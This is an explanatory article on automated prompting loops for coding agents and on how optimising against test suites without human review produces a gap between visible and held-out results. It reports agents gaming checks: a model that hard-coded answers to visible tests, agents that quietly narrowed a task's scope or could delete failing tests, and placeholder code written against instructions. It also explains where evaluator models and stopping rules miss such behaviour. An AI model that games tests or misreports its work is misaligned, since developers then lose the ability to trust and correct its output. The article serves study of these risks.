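# Automated Prompting Loops for Coding Agents and the Risks of Optimising Against Tests Without Human Review

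## Coding agents, the loops around them, and tests as a measure

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands, and continues until it determines that a programming task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Usually, a developer types a request, reads the agent's output, and types the next request. During 2026, a growing number of developers began to automate these steps with a program that finds work, prompts the agent, checks the result against tests or a benchmark, and starts again, sometimes without anyone ever reading the code. This arrangement depends on the tests, but they measure only part of what a developer wants from software, and an agent can improve that part while damaging the rest.

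### Inside one session

A language model by itself only produces text. To change anything in a project, it needs a harness, which is the software and settings it runs in: its tools, permissions, memory files and checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request for a specific action such as running a command. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

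Anthropic's developer documentation describes one such session, which starts with the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent first runs the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads `auth.ts` and its test file, edits `auth.ts`, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass. Finally, the agent sends a short message reporting the fix, with no tool call, and the session ends. This cycle of calling a tool, reading the result and acting again is the inner loop.

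The session ended because the model stopped calling tools. A developer can cap the number of turns or the spending, but nothing outside the model confirmed that the work was finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that each new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, so anything the next session needs to know must be saved in a file.

### Outside the session

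Now suppose the developer of the same project writes a short script that runs the tests every night. If any fail, the script starts an agent session with the failure output as the prompt. When the session ends, the script runs the tests itself, regardless of what the agent reported. If any still fail, it starts another session, and after five attempts it stops and leaves a report. The script is an outer loop, which is a program around the agent that supplies prompts, checks results and determines whether to run the agent again. The developer writes the script once and doesn't write prompts for individual failures.

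A working loop can be a single shell script. *Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) describes one for fixing flaky tests, which fail on one run and pass on the next. The script runs the tests, reruns the failures, and gives Claude a condensed record of what went wrong. It then sends Claude's changes to Codex for review, and the two go back and forth for at most five rounds. Claude may edit the application and the tests, but not the script. Letting Claude edit the tests makes sense for this job because a flaky test is often itself at fault, but it also allows Claude to turn a failure into a pass by weakening the test.

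The boundary between the two loops is a little less clear than the nightly script suggests, because an outer loop need not start a fresh session each time. In Claude Code, the developer can use the `/goal` command to set a finishing condition. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* (2026), a separate evaluator model checks the condition whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition isn't met. In *The Coming Loop*, the programmer Armin Ronacher distinguishes the loops by what determines that the work is over. In the inner loop, the model stops and a person reviews, whereas in an outer loop the harness determines when the work is over.

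In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) counts a process as a loop only if the result of one run changes the next action. By this test, a script on a timer that sends the same request every morning, regardless of what happened the day before, is a scheduled prompt rather than a loop.

### June 2026

The Ralph loop, which gives an agent the same prompt again and again while progress accumulates in files, dates from July 2025. The makers of coding agents added looping commands to their products in the spring of 2026, and in June prominent people began telling other developers to work this way.

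Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, traced the sequence of events. In an interview released on 2 June, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said, "I don't prompt Claude anymore." He explained that loops did the prompting for him and that his job was now to write them. On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who wrote the agent program OpenClaw and is an engineer at OpenAI according to TechSpot, told developers in a post to stop prompting coding agents and said, "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." The post had more than eight million views by mid-July. On the same day as the post, Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, named the practice and described it as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. He also said he was sceptical and warned about the cost.

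One of the ruder reactions that Lulla and colleagues collected dismissed loops as "a renamed cron job", cron being the decades-old Unix tool for running commands on a schedule. Some developers suspected a commercial motive, since loops use many tokens (the units of text that models process) and AI companies sell tokens. Both of the famous statements came from people employed by such companies, though this does not make the advice wrong. In the practitioners' writing that Lulla and colleagues studied, the claimed benefits rested on anecdote and self-report.

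In August 2026 they searched 36,487 public software repositories on GitHub and confirmed autonomous agent loops in 217, or about 0.6%. The count misses loops that developers run on private machines, because those leave no trace in the repository. It also includes many loops that have little to do with unattended programming. Of the 217, 180 ran mainly in response to events in the repository, and most of those were automatic reviews of proposed changes. So the count doesn't show whether letting agents write code in a loop is common or rare.

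### What a passing test establishes

Most loops need a machine-readable signal of success, and software projects already have several. A unit test calls one small part of a program with a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. An integration test does the same for several parts working together. A project's tests form its test suite, and the share that pass is the pass rate. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or measurements that yields a score, such as the number of milliseconds a program takes to process a standard file. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the project and runs its test suite whenever a developer submits a change. Teams often set it to block changes that fail.

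These checks suit a loop because they run in seconds or minutes and give a clear result. Anthropic recommends criteria such as the number of tests passed because, with a stated threshold, the model does not have to judge what is "good enough" and is less likely to stop early.

Suppose `auth.ts` should reject a login token, the credential that keeps a user signed in, once it is more than 60 minutes old. A test creates a token, moves the clock forward 61 minutes, and checks that the code rejects it. The test fails, so an agent tries to fix the code. A correct fix compares the token's age with the limit. One bad fix rejects tokens that are exactly 61 minutes old but accepts those that are 62 minutes old, and another rejects every token, so nobody can log in. The test passes with all three fixes, because a pass shows only that this version of the code, run in this environment, rejected this token.

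More tests would expose both bad repairs, and a second test with a fresh token would immediately catch the worse one. But a test suite is finite, while most programs have a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built the tests for *SpecBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, with some care, but acknowledge that a program that passes them all may still be wrong in uses they don't cover. The expected value in a test can also be wrong, in which case incorrect output passes.

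The suite also leaves some qualities untested. The token test would still pass if the new code were ten times slower, wrote users' passwords to a log file, or confused the next person who had to change it. Developers can include some of these qualities in the loop's instructions as measurable targets. Lhotka (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, advises them to do this for performance, memory use, startup time and cost, and not to be surprised when an agent ignores whatever they left out. It is harder to set a measurable target for how easy the code is to understand.

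Tests are still very good at keeping known behaviour from breaking, and a loop that repairs a well-understood failure can rely heavily on them. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, found that running an agent until the tests passed worked when the tests described the job. It failed when the job was to develop a feature his team did not yet understand, because the tests covered only what the team already knew, and a screen could look complete but store nothing.

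### When the score and the goal separate

A test pass rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. Proxies are common and mostly harmless as long as nobody optimises them very hard. A loop does, since every iteration is meant to raise the pass rate, and a measure optimised that hard tends to lose its value as a measure, an effect usually called Goodhart's law.

To find out whether it has, an evaluator needs a second measurement that the agent could not work towards. Visible tests are the ones that the agent can run and optimise against. Held-out tests are ones it never sees, and their only use is to judge the finished work. If the program does what the developer asked, it should do about equally well on both, provided that the held-out tests demand nothing that the original request did not. Zhao and colleagues turn the difference into a number:

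reward hacking gap = visible-test pass rate − held-out pass rate

If an agent's program passes 100% of the visible tests and 70% of the held-out tests, the gap is 30 percentage points. This gap is a valid measure only if the held-out tests stay hidden from both the agent and any outer loop. If an outer loop uses them to choose between versions, it is optimising for them, even if the agent never reads them.

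Overfitting is one way a gap can open. It means fitting the measured cases so closely that the gain does not carry over to others. The repair that rejects tokens of exactly 61 minutes is an extreme example. Reward hacking is a broader term for any case in which the proxy goes up without the goal being achieved. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. A coding loop does not train the model, but the test results still steer the work through the prompts and the choice of which version to keep.

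Reward hacking, in the sense used here, includes unintentional failures as well as deliberate exploits, although the word "hacking" suggests intent. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build whole systems from a written specification, including a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) and a database. In one run Codex, using the model GPT-5.2-Codex, produced a "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing, which was a deliberate exploit. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query operation. Each piece passed its own test, but the program broke when a single query combined several operations. The agents had unintentionally caused this failure by working through the visible tests one feature at a time and never building the shared structure that the features needed. When Zhao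 and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare and unintentional failures were much more common.

A broad definition can include failures that don't involve cheating. Some of those database failures may show only that combining features is difficult and that the agent wasn't capable of it. The gap measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but it doesn't identify the cause. For a developer about to ship the program, the overstatement is more urgent, since a broken query fails in the same way whatever caused it. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because forbidding an agent to cheat won't fix a program that it built badly without cheating.

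### The only thing left that can reject bad work

In conventional development, a colleague reads a change after it passes its tests. The colleague can reject it for reasons that nobody thought to write a test for, for example because the code accepts 62-minute tokens, or because it works but no one will be able to maintain it. Reviewers do miss many problems, and developers disagree sharply about whether reading every line is still worth the time.

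Agents now produce code faster than people can read it, and as that happens, Zhao and colleagues write, "oversight collapses onto a single surface: the automated test suite." A second model acting as reviewer, like Codex in Zarar's script, adds some oversight beyond the tests, but Macedo warns against treating its verdict as equivalent to a test, since it is the model's opinion. An evaluator model that only checks whether a stated condition holds adds even less. If the condition is that all tests in a folder pass, it checks only whether they pass, not whether they are the right tests.

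Published loop designs rely heavily on automated checks. Macedo examined fifty loops in a public catalogue, the Loop Library, and recorded how each one mainly verified its work. Thirty-five used a deterministic check or a fixed rule, 11 used a model's judgement, and one used a person. These are designs, not records of use, and somebody may still review the change proposed by a loop that checks itself with tests before accepting it. If nobody does, only the automated check can reject bad work, and the loop moves on to the next task once the repair that accepts 62-minute tokens passes its test.

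## How a loop finds work and writes the prompts

In July 2025 the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the Ralph loop in a blog post, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, naming it after a hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. In its purest form the technique is one line of shell:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

`while :` repeats everything up to `done` forever, and `cat PROMPT.md |` feeds a text file to the agent as its prompt. The agent works until its inner loop ends, and the shell then starts a new session with the same file. The command itself contains no task or test. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), the version Huntley first posted called Amp, another coding agent.

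Huntley used this loop to build CURSED, a new programming language with its own compiler. In each session, the agent reads the project's specifications and a prioritised to-do list, `fix_plan.md`, and chooses the most important item. It searches the code to make sure the item hasn't already been built, writes it, and runs the tests for that part. If they pass, it updates the list and commits the change to git, which stores the project's history. Then the session ends and the shell starts another. More elaborate loops divide this work differently between script and model, but they still need a trigger, a task, a prompt, a run, a check, a record and a decision about whether to go again.

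### Fresh sessions, old files

Huntley restarts the agent each time because of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He assumed a context window of about 170,000 tokens and found that results got worse as it filled. A long session fills it with old test output and abandoned ideas. Restarting clears these out, but the agent then has to reread the specifications and the plan every time, which Huntley admits is wasteful. He also tells the agent to do only one thing per session and to hand bulky jobs, such as summarising test results, to subagents, which are helper agents with their own context windows.

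A second reason to start fresh is that errors persist in a conversation. Anthropic's official Ralph plugin, released in December 2025, kept the agent in one session. In *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, Wojcik (2026) points out that if Claude makes a bad assumption in the second iteration, the plugin carries it into the third, whereas the shell loop passes on only what is on disk. Dex similarly complained that the plugin missed the point of cutting work into small pieces with independent context windows.

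But a mistake saved to disk persists through every restart. Huntley was a month into CURSED before he noticed that his specification defined the same keyword for two opposing purposes. Every new session had read that contradiction, and he lost a lot of time to it.

The two main agents, Claude Code and Codex, have since added ways both to continue a conversation and to start a new one. Their `/goal` commands continue one conversation until a condition holds. Anthropic's cloud scheduled tasks usually open a new session for each run, while Codex automations can either start fresh or return to the same conversation as "thread" automations. Continuing makes sense when the next step depends on what the agent has just learned, as in tracking down a slow database query. A new session is better suited to a long list of separate jobs, since most of the old conversation is irrelevant to the next job.

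### Where the tasks come from

Ralph takes its tasks from a plan that the agent writes. Huntley first discusses the requirements with the agent at length and has it write the specifications. He then runs the loop with a planning prompt, which tells the agent to use up to 500 subagents to compare the code with the specifications and list whatever is missing. Farr's *The Ralph Playbook* treats planning and building as two modes of the same loop. The planning prompt has the agent produce only a to-do list, with no code or commits, and the building prompt has it work through that list.

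Huntley watches this list more closely than anything else, and he has deleted it several times and had the agent generate a new one. Dex once wrote half a page about a productivity tool he wanted, had one Ralph loop turn it into specifications and another build the tool, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The result was poor, and when he later read the specifications, they were far from what he had meant.

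Even with a good plan, the agent can misjudge what work remains. In CURSED it would search the code for an existing feature, miss it, conclude that it hadn't been written, and write it again. Huntley added an instruction not to assume that anything was missing, but he still calls this problem the Achilles' heel of the method.

Events are a more restrictive source of work. Anthropic's scheduled tasks can start when someone opens a pull request (a proposed change awaiting acceptance) or when a monitoring system reports too many errors. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent receives an alert, compares the error with recent commits and opens a draft fix for the engineer on call. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a pipeline at his company that turns customers' support tickets into pull requests. People review every fix, and so far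 they know of no false positives. In both cases, someone or something outside the loop has established that there is a problem, but the agent still has to work out what it is.

A schedule sets when the agent runs, but the prompt may leave open what it should do. `/loop 5m check the deploy` leaves very little open, but in Osmani's morning loop the agent has much more to decide. It reads the previous day's build failures, the open issues and the recent commits, and writes its findings to a file. It then decides which findings are worth acting on and sends a subagent to draft a fix for each.

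A loop can also start from a measured shortfall. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the example of reducing a checkout page's p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to below 120 milliseconds. The agent decides what to change to meet the target the developer has set. The autoresearch loop, which keeps a change only if it improves a score, is another example.

Finally, the agent can propose its own tasks. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes the maintenance prompt that Claude Code supplies when a developer types `/loop` with no instructions. The agent first continues unfinished work from the conversation, then deals with review comments and failed builds on the current pull request. If nothing is pending, it looks for bugs or code to simplify. The prompt rules out new initiatives beyond this and allows irreversible actions, such as deleting things, only where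 they continue something already authorised. Huntley's CURSED prompt was looser. If the language lacked a library module, the agent could write a specification for it and then build it. The agent was also to update existing specifications if it found inconsistencies in them.

A loop generates its own tasks when the output of one run becomes the task list for the next. This happens in planning modes and self-proposed maintenance, and partly in Osmani's triage. It doesn't happen when the tasks come from an alert or a human-written backlog, although the agent may still choose the order. The difference matters because tests can't show whether a task was worth doing. Huntley told Dex and others about "overbaking", which happens when someone leaves Ralph running too long and it starts adding bizarre features, such as post-quantum cryptography. Those features could have passed every test the agent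 wrote for them.

Software Mansion's *Designing Loops* grades common jobs partly by this standard. It considers fixing a build failure suitable for a loop if the change is clean and the number of attempts is capped, and optimisation experiments suitable if each is isolated. It advises leaving a draft for a person when the job is an open-ended feature, where the check is human judgement. It considers changes to a system's architecture unsuitable.

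### Writing the prompt

A Ralph prompt is the same every time, so the developer has to add whatever they learn to the file as another rule. Huntley compares this to putting up signs in a playground after a child has fallen off the slide. The CURSED prompt he published has four numbered instructions for the job, followed by seventeen more rules. In one of these rules, written in capitals, he forbids placeholder implementations and threatens to yell.

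That rule didn't always work. Huntley found that Claude tended to write minimal versions that compiled but did little, and he warns readers that it may ignore the instruction at first. He attributes this to training, which he says has taught the models to seek a reward for code that compiles. His remedy was to run more loops that searched for placeholders and added them to the to-do list, which gave the loop more work but did nothing to prevent new placeholders.

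Loops that respond to events have to add fresh information to the prompt, and they can add too much or too little. CURSED once produced so many compilation errors that the list alone filled Claude's context window, so Huntley gave the file to Google's Gemini to turn into a plan. A prompt can also include too little. When a monitoring system sends an alert to one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, the text is labelled as untrusted data, because someone with a stolen access token could have sent it. The agent treats the alert as background unless the saved prompt includes an instruction to act on it.

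With the `/goal` commands, the prompt and the finishing condition are the same text. OpenAI's *Prompting* states this for Codex, and Claude Code likewise uses the condition as its first instruction. Anything the developer leaves out is therefore missing from both the instruction and the check. A goal such as "Improve performance" gives Codex nothing to verify. OpenAI's recommended example, a goal for a checkout page, also names the benchmark to use, requires the correctness tests to keep passing, limits which files the agent may touch, and explains what to report if it gets stuck. Codex will help draft such a goal, though OpenAI advises the developer to tighten the draft before starting.

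### Running unattended

Once it has a prompt, the agent runs as it would in any other session, except that nobody is there to answer questions. Setting a goal in Claude Code does not grant any permissions, so in manual mode the agent may stop at the first test command and wait for approval. Anthropic's cloud tasks normally start in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. After repeated blocks, the run stops and waits for a person to respond, possibly overnight.

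According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled Codex runs never ask for approval if the organisation's policy allows that, and the developer limits them through a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can reach. In a read-only sandbox, any attempt to edit a file fails. With full access, the agent can change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI warns carries elevated risk.

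When several agents work on one project, they can overwrite each other's files. Both products therefore use git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project that have their own files and branches but share a history. Claude Code blocks file edits and git commands that would reach from a worktree into the main copy. Its `/batch` command has Claude split one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request. The isolation isn't complete, as Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* notes that if a developer approves a command in one worktree and chooses not to be asked again, the approval normally applies in all of them.

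Separate copies of the code also only postpone some conflicts. In August 2025 Dex spent an hour writing coding standards, half of it with an engineer who knew the codebase, and started a Ralph loop with the instruction to make the code match. Six hours later the loop reported that it was finished. The team's feedback was mostly positive, but by then colleagues had changed the same files, and nobody merged the work. Dex now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change each morning.

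### Judging whether the work is done

Huntley calls anything that can reject bad code "backpressure". It includes tests, compilers, security scanners and type checkers, which catch errors such as passing text to a function that expects a number. He wants these checks to be fast, because slow ones allow fewer attempts. He wrote CURSED's compiler in Rust, whose strict rules reject a lot of incorrect code but which is slow to compile. He also allowed only one subagent to build and test, even when hundreds were searching and writing files.

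A script can read the result of such a check directly. The *Ralph Cursor Guide* shows a loop for replacing an old coding pattern throughout a project. The loop stops only when a text search finds no remaining uses of the pattern and the code compiles, regardless of what the agent reports.

With Claude Code's `/goal`, an evaluator model decides after each turn whether the agent should keep working. The evaluator, by default Anthropic's small, fast Haiku, reads the goal's condition and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, it returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with the reason as guidance, "met" ends the goal, and "impossible" ends it as a failure.

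The evaluator judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation and does not run commands or open files itself. If the condition is that all tests in `test/auth` pass, the agent has to run them so the evaluator can read the output. An agent that deleted a failing test beforehand would also produce clean output, and the evaluator would catch this only if the deletion appeared in the conversation and the condition ruled it out. Anthropic suggests adding constraints such as "no other test file is modified". A developer who wants a firmer check can use a Stop hook, a script of their own that runs whenever the agent tries to finish.

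In Codex, the model doing the work also marks the goal complete, but the continuation prompts require it to first check the objective against test results, changed files and other evidence. According to OpenAI's guide, a model's belief that it has probably finished is not enough. Anthropic's judge has the advantage of not having done the work, but it is a smaller model and can't check anything itself. Codex can run another test before it decides, but it is judging its own work. Neither company's guide reports how often its method accepts unfinished work.

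An agent in a Ralph loop can narrow the task it was given. AI Hero's *Tips for AI Coding with Ralph Wiggum* describes a developer who wanted tests for every command in a project. After three iterations the agent reported that it had covered all "user-facing" commands. It had decided that commands marked as internal didn't count, although the developer used them, and had excluded them from the measurement of coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. A script that checked only the coverage figure would therefore have missed the omission. The author fixed the problem by listing exactly which files and edge cases to include.

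Scheduled tasks have a simpler version of this problem. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, the status "Succeeded" means the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. The agent may still have failed to reach a server or do the job, and the developer can find that out only by opening the transcript.

### What the next run inherits

Git keeps the code and its history from one run to the next. Huntley has the agent commit whenever the tests pass, so he can return to an earlier state. When he wakes up to a project that no longer compiles, he decides whether to discard the night's work and restart the loop or write new prompts that might rescue it.

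Git doesn't record why the agent did something unless the agent writes it down. Huntley noticed that later sessions had to decide whether to fix, change or delete a failing test without knowing what it was for. So he told the agent to explain, beside each test, what it checks and why that matters, and he found that this helped later sessions decide. It seems a sensible precaution for any loop that can edit its own tests, although the explanation comes from the same agent that wrote the test.

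Other lessons go into memory files, which the harness loads at the start of each session. In Ralph this file is `AGENT.md`, where the agent notes, for example, the right build command. Huntley had to forbid the agent from putting status reports there. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code: `CLAUDE.md` files, where developers write standing instructions, and "auto memory", where Claude keeps notes on what it has learned. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto memory, so these notes have to stay short.

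These files guide the agent but cannot force it to comply. Anthropic describes them as context and advises developers to use a hook, which runs outside the model, to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. Claude may therefore still edit the tests when `CLAUDE.md` tells it not to.

An agent can also rewrite its own instructions. One of OpenAI's example automations has Codex read the previous day's sessions and update any skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) that caused problems. This may well improve later runs, but a bad update would also affect them, and no test of the software would reveal it directly.

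### Stopping rules and running costs

Huntley's one-line loop runs until someone interrupts it. Wojcik's version stops after a given number of iterations, whether or not the work is finished. Products have added other limits. According to *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026), the Codex `/goal` command shipped on 30 April 2026 and keeps going until the agent achieves the goal, the token budget runs out or the developer steps in. OpenAI made it generally available three weeks later, in an announcement that described work continuing for hours or days (reproduced in gihyo.jp, 2026). If the token budget runs out before the agent achieves the goal, Codex summarises its progress and what is blocking it, and does not count the goal as complete.

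A developer can add "or stop after 20 turns" to a goal in Claude Code, but this limit can be less strict than it looks because the evaluator enforces it by reading the agent's own progress reports in the conversation. A counter in a shell script doesn't rely on those reports.

Both products also try to detect agents that have stopped making progress. Claude Code ends the automatic turns after several in a row without a tool call, and Codex suppresses the next automatic turn after just one. Neither rule catches an agent that keeps running the same failing test, because each run is a tool call. Recurring `/loop` tasks expire after seven days, which limits how long a forgotten one can run, but Anthropic's cloud tasks normally continue until the developer pauses or deletes them.

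Each extra run adds to the token bill. *The Ralph Wiggum Loop from First Principles*, a set of notes on one of Huntley's videos, puts the cost of a Ralph loop at about $10.42 an hour, or roughly $250 a day. That is one practitioner's figure, and it would change with the model and the number of subagents. Anthropic describes the evaluator's share of the cost as typically negligible. The main agent accounts for most of the bill, so Anthropic advises trying a large job on a small part first, using cheaper models for simple tasks, and using ordinary scripts for repetitive steps.

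### A loop for flaky tests

A developer can have a script do much of this instead of a model, as Zarar did in his September 2026 loop for flaky tests. He described the procedure in a prompt and had an agent write the shell script. The script controls the order of steps, keeps the counters and publishes changes. It calls a model only to diagnose a failure, change code or review a change.

The script starts from a clean copy of the project's main branch and runs the full test suite. If everything passes, it adds one to a count of clean runs. If anything fails, it resets the count to zero, reruns the failures and saves the complete logs to disk. Tests that run at the same time mix their output, so the last lines of a log may have little to do with the failure. The script therefore extracts the failure messages, test names and relevant line numbers into a digest of at most 64 kilobytes. Claude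 gets the digest and can read more of the log if it needs to.

The script and the environment files are off limits to Claude, which also may not commit or publish anything. After Claude makes a change, Codex receives only that patch and a checklist of common faults in Elixir, the project's programming language. Codex must answer in a fixed format, either "ok" or a list of findings with file and line, so the script can reject a malformed answer and send valid findings back to Claude. The script ends after three consecutive clean runs of the full suite or after twenty runs in all, and it opens a single pull request if the code has changed.

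In one case a test failed because a process received an email message that it didn't handle. To fix this, Claude isolated the call that sent the email and put the test's assertions, the statements that compare actual with expected results, inside a function that the mailer would call. Codex pointed out that the production code catches errors in that function, so the test could pass even if its assertions failed. The next version of the fix passed the values back to the test and checked them there.

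The stopping rule is less convincing. Suppose one remaining test fails independently on one run in twenty. It passes three runs in a row with probability 0.95³, or about 86%, so the loop will usually stop without seeing it fail. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the script would need 59 runs, nearly three times its limit. Three clean runs are good evidence against a test that fails half the time, but only weak evidence against rarer failures.

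The token bill also doesn't include the work of accepting the result. At the consultancy thoughtbot, several promising attempts to fix a group of flaky tests had failed, and developers were seriously recommending deleting the whole group. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, then produced a solution in one night. The team needed another two weeks to adopt it, according to the title of thoughtbot's *AI's "overnight" solution for our flaky tests took two weeks to adopt*.

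## Keeping a change when the score improves, and what that does to everything else

Zarar's loop for flaky tests has a natural end, because at some point the tests stop failing. Making a program faster has no such end, since somebody can nearly always find a little more speed. For open-ended jobs like this, developers use an autoresearch loop, which in outline runs like this:

```
best_code  = starting code
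best_score = run and score best_code

repeat until the budget runs out:
    new_code  = agent's edited copy of best_code    (propose)
    new_score = run and score new_code              (run, score)
    if new_score beats best_score:
        best_code  = new_code                       (keep)
        best_score = new_score
    else:
        throw new_code away                         (revert)
```

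In practice, the loop uses git to keep or revert changes. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026), the agent tries one idea per experiment, commits it before measuring, and resets the project if the score hasn't improved. It stops when the budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without progress.

The `if` line compares two numbers, so any property of the new code that doesn't affect those numbers doesn't affect whether the loop keeps the code.

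### Karpathy's experiment

The loop takes its name from *autoresearch*, a project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. Karpathy gives a coding agent the training code for a small language model and leaves it to experiment overnight. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which contains the model and its training procedure. The data preparation and evaluation are in `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, and the human writes instructions in `program.md`.

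Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU and produces a single score, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it did not train on, so a lower score means better predictions. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night.

Two of these choices also block easy ways of improving the score without improving the model. The agent can't improve the score by training for longer, because every run lasts five minutes, or merely by changing how the model splits text into tokens, because the score counts bits per byte rather than per token.

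VentureBeat reported that in one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Applied together to a larger model, the helpful changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. According to the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's model-training project, these changes came from a private version of autoresearch, so the public code is not exactly what produced them.

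This gain was probably real. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, but the record is for a 24-layer one, and the test for matching GPT-2 combines 22 evaluations. Karpathy trained the larger model five times with identical settings, and the average score was 0.2690, comfortably above the 0.2565 required. An improvement that only exploited a quirk of the five-minute runs would probably not have carried over to the larger model.

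The blogger adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not recur in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying, "These things are fragile." A researcher asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, since each one favours changes that suit that particular text.

*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics complained the idea rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that have tuned models automatically for years, usually by random variation or evolutionary search. Karpathy replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful. He is probably right, but an agent that may rewrite the whole file can also make the code unreadable, which a tuning program limited to adjusting ten settings can't do.

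### A chain, a chain with a memory, and a tree

*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes each step of such a search as choosing an earlier version to start from, an idea to test, and the code that implements it. Search rules differ mainly in how they choose the starting version.

Suppose a program passes 60% of its visible tests. One edit raises that to 70%, and the next lowers it to 65%. Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues call "Linear" and credit to Huntley, the loop follows a single chain in which each edit builds on the latest version. It continues from the 65% version and delivers whatever it has at the end. An autoresearch loop also follows one chain, but it keeps the best version so far, so it discards the 65% version and tries another edit on the 70% version.

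A tree search keeps all three versions and can branch from any of them. AIDE, the tree search that Zhao and colleagues tested, picks the most promising version at each step and has the agent draft a new solution, debug a broken one, or improve a working one. The agent sees only the versions on the path from the starting code to the one it is extending, so it may repeat an idea that already failed on another branch.

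Retaining the best version protects a project from a bad edit, but it also rules out improvements that need a temporary loss. An agent might have to reorganise a module before it can make it much faster, and the reorganisation alone might slow the program slightly. A single chain can continue from the slower version, but an autoresearch loop discards it unless the agent makes both changes in one experiment. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a loop with this rule, acknowledges that it "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing", meaning that the search accepts only changes that improve the score, and that this affects which ideas the agent proposes. A tree can in principle return to the slower version, but AIDE may never do so because it favours high-scoring versions.

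Searches can also run in parallel. VentureBeat describes 35 agents on a shared network that ran 333 experiments in one night and told one another what had worked. When one found a better way to set a model's starting values, 23 others adopted it within hours. Sharing results this way would spread a false gain as quickly as a real one.

All three rules use only the score, and when Zhao and colleagues compared them, none reliably closed the gap between visible and held-out tests.

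### How an unmeasured quality declines

The keep rule can harm a quality that nobody measures. Suppose every proposed change affects both the score and how easy the code is to read. The loop keeps any change that raises the score, even if it makes the code harder to read.

The following numbers are illustrative. Let both effects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let the correlation between them be −0.3. This is a mild conflict, in which changes that raise the score tend to reduce readability slightly. On average, a kept change raises the score by √(2/π), or about 0.80 standard deviations. Its average effect on readability is the correlation times that figure:

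−0.3 × 0.80 ≈ −0.24

Each kept change therefore lowers readability by about 0.24 standard deviations on average, and 100 kept changes lower it by about 24. One standard deviation is the size of a typical change's effect, so the total is comparable to 24 ordinary damaging edits with no improvements to offset them. The total varies by chance by about 10 either way, but more than 99 projects in 100 would still end up less readable than they began. Nearly all of these changes would look harmless when read on their own, because 0.24 is small compared with the normal variation between edits.

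With zero correlation, the average loss disappears, and a project is as likely to become more readable as less. The total still drifts by about 10 in either direction because the loop doesn't correct a run of bad luck.

Zero correlation doesn't help if the average proposal makes the code more complicated, though. An agent looking for speed usually adds something, such as a cache, a special case or a second version of a function. If the average proposal costs 0.2 standard deviations of readability, the average kept change costs at least that much too, whatever its effect on the score. The two causes add up:

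| Correlation with the score | Average effect of a proposal | Average effect of a kept change | After 100 kept changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.24 | −24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −20 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.44 | −44 |

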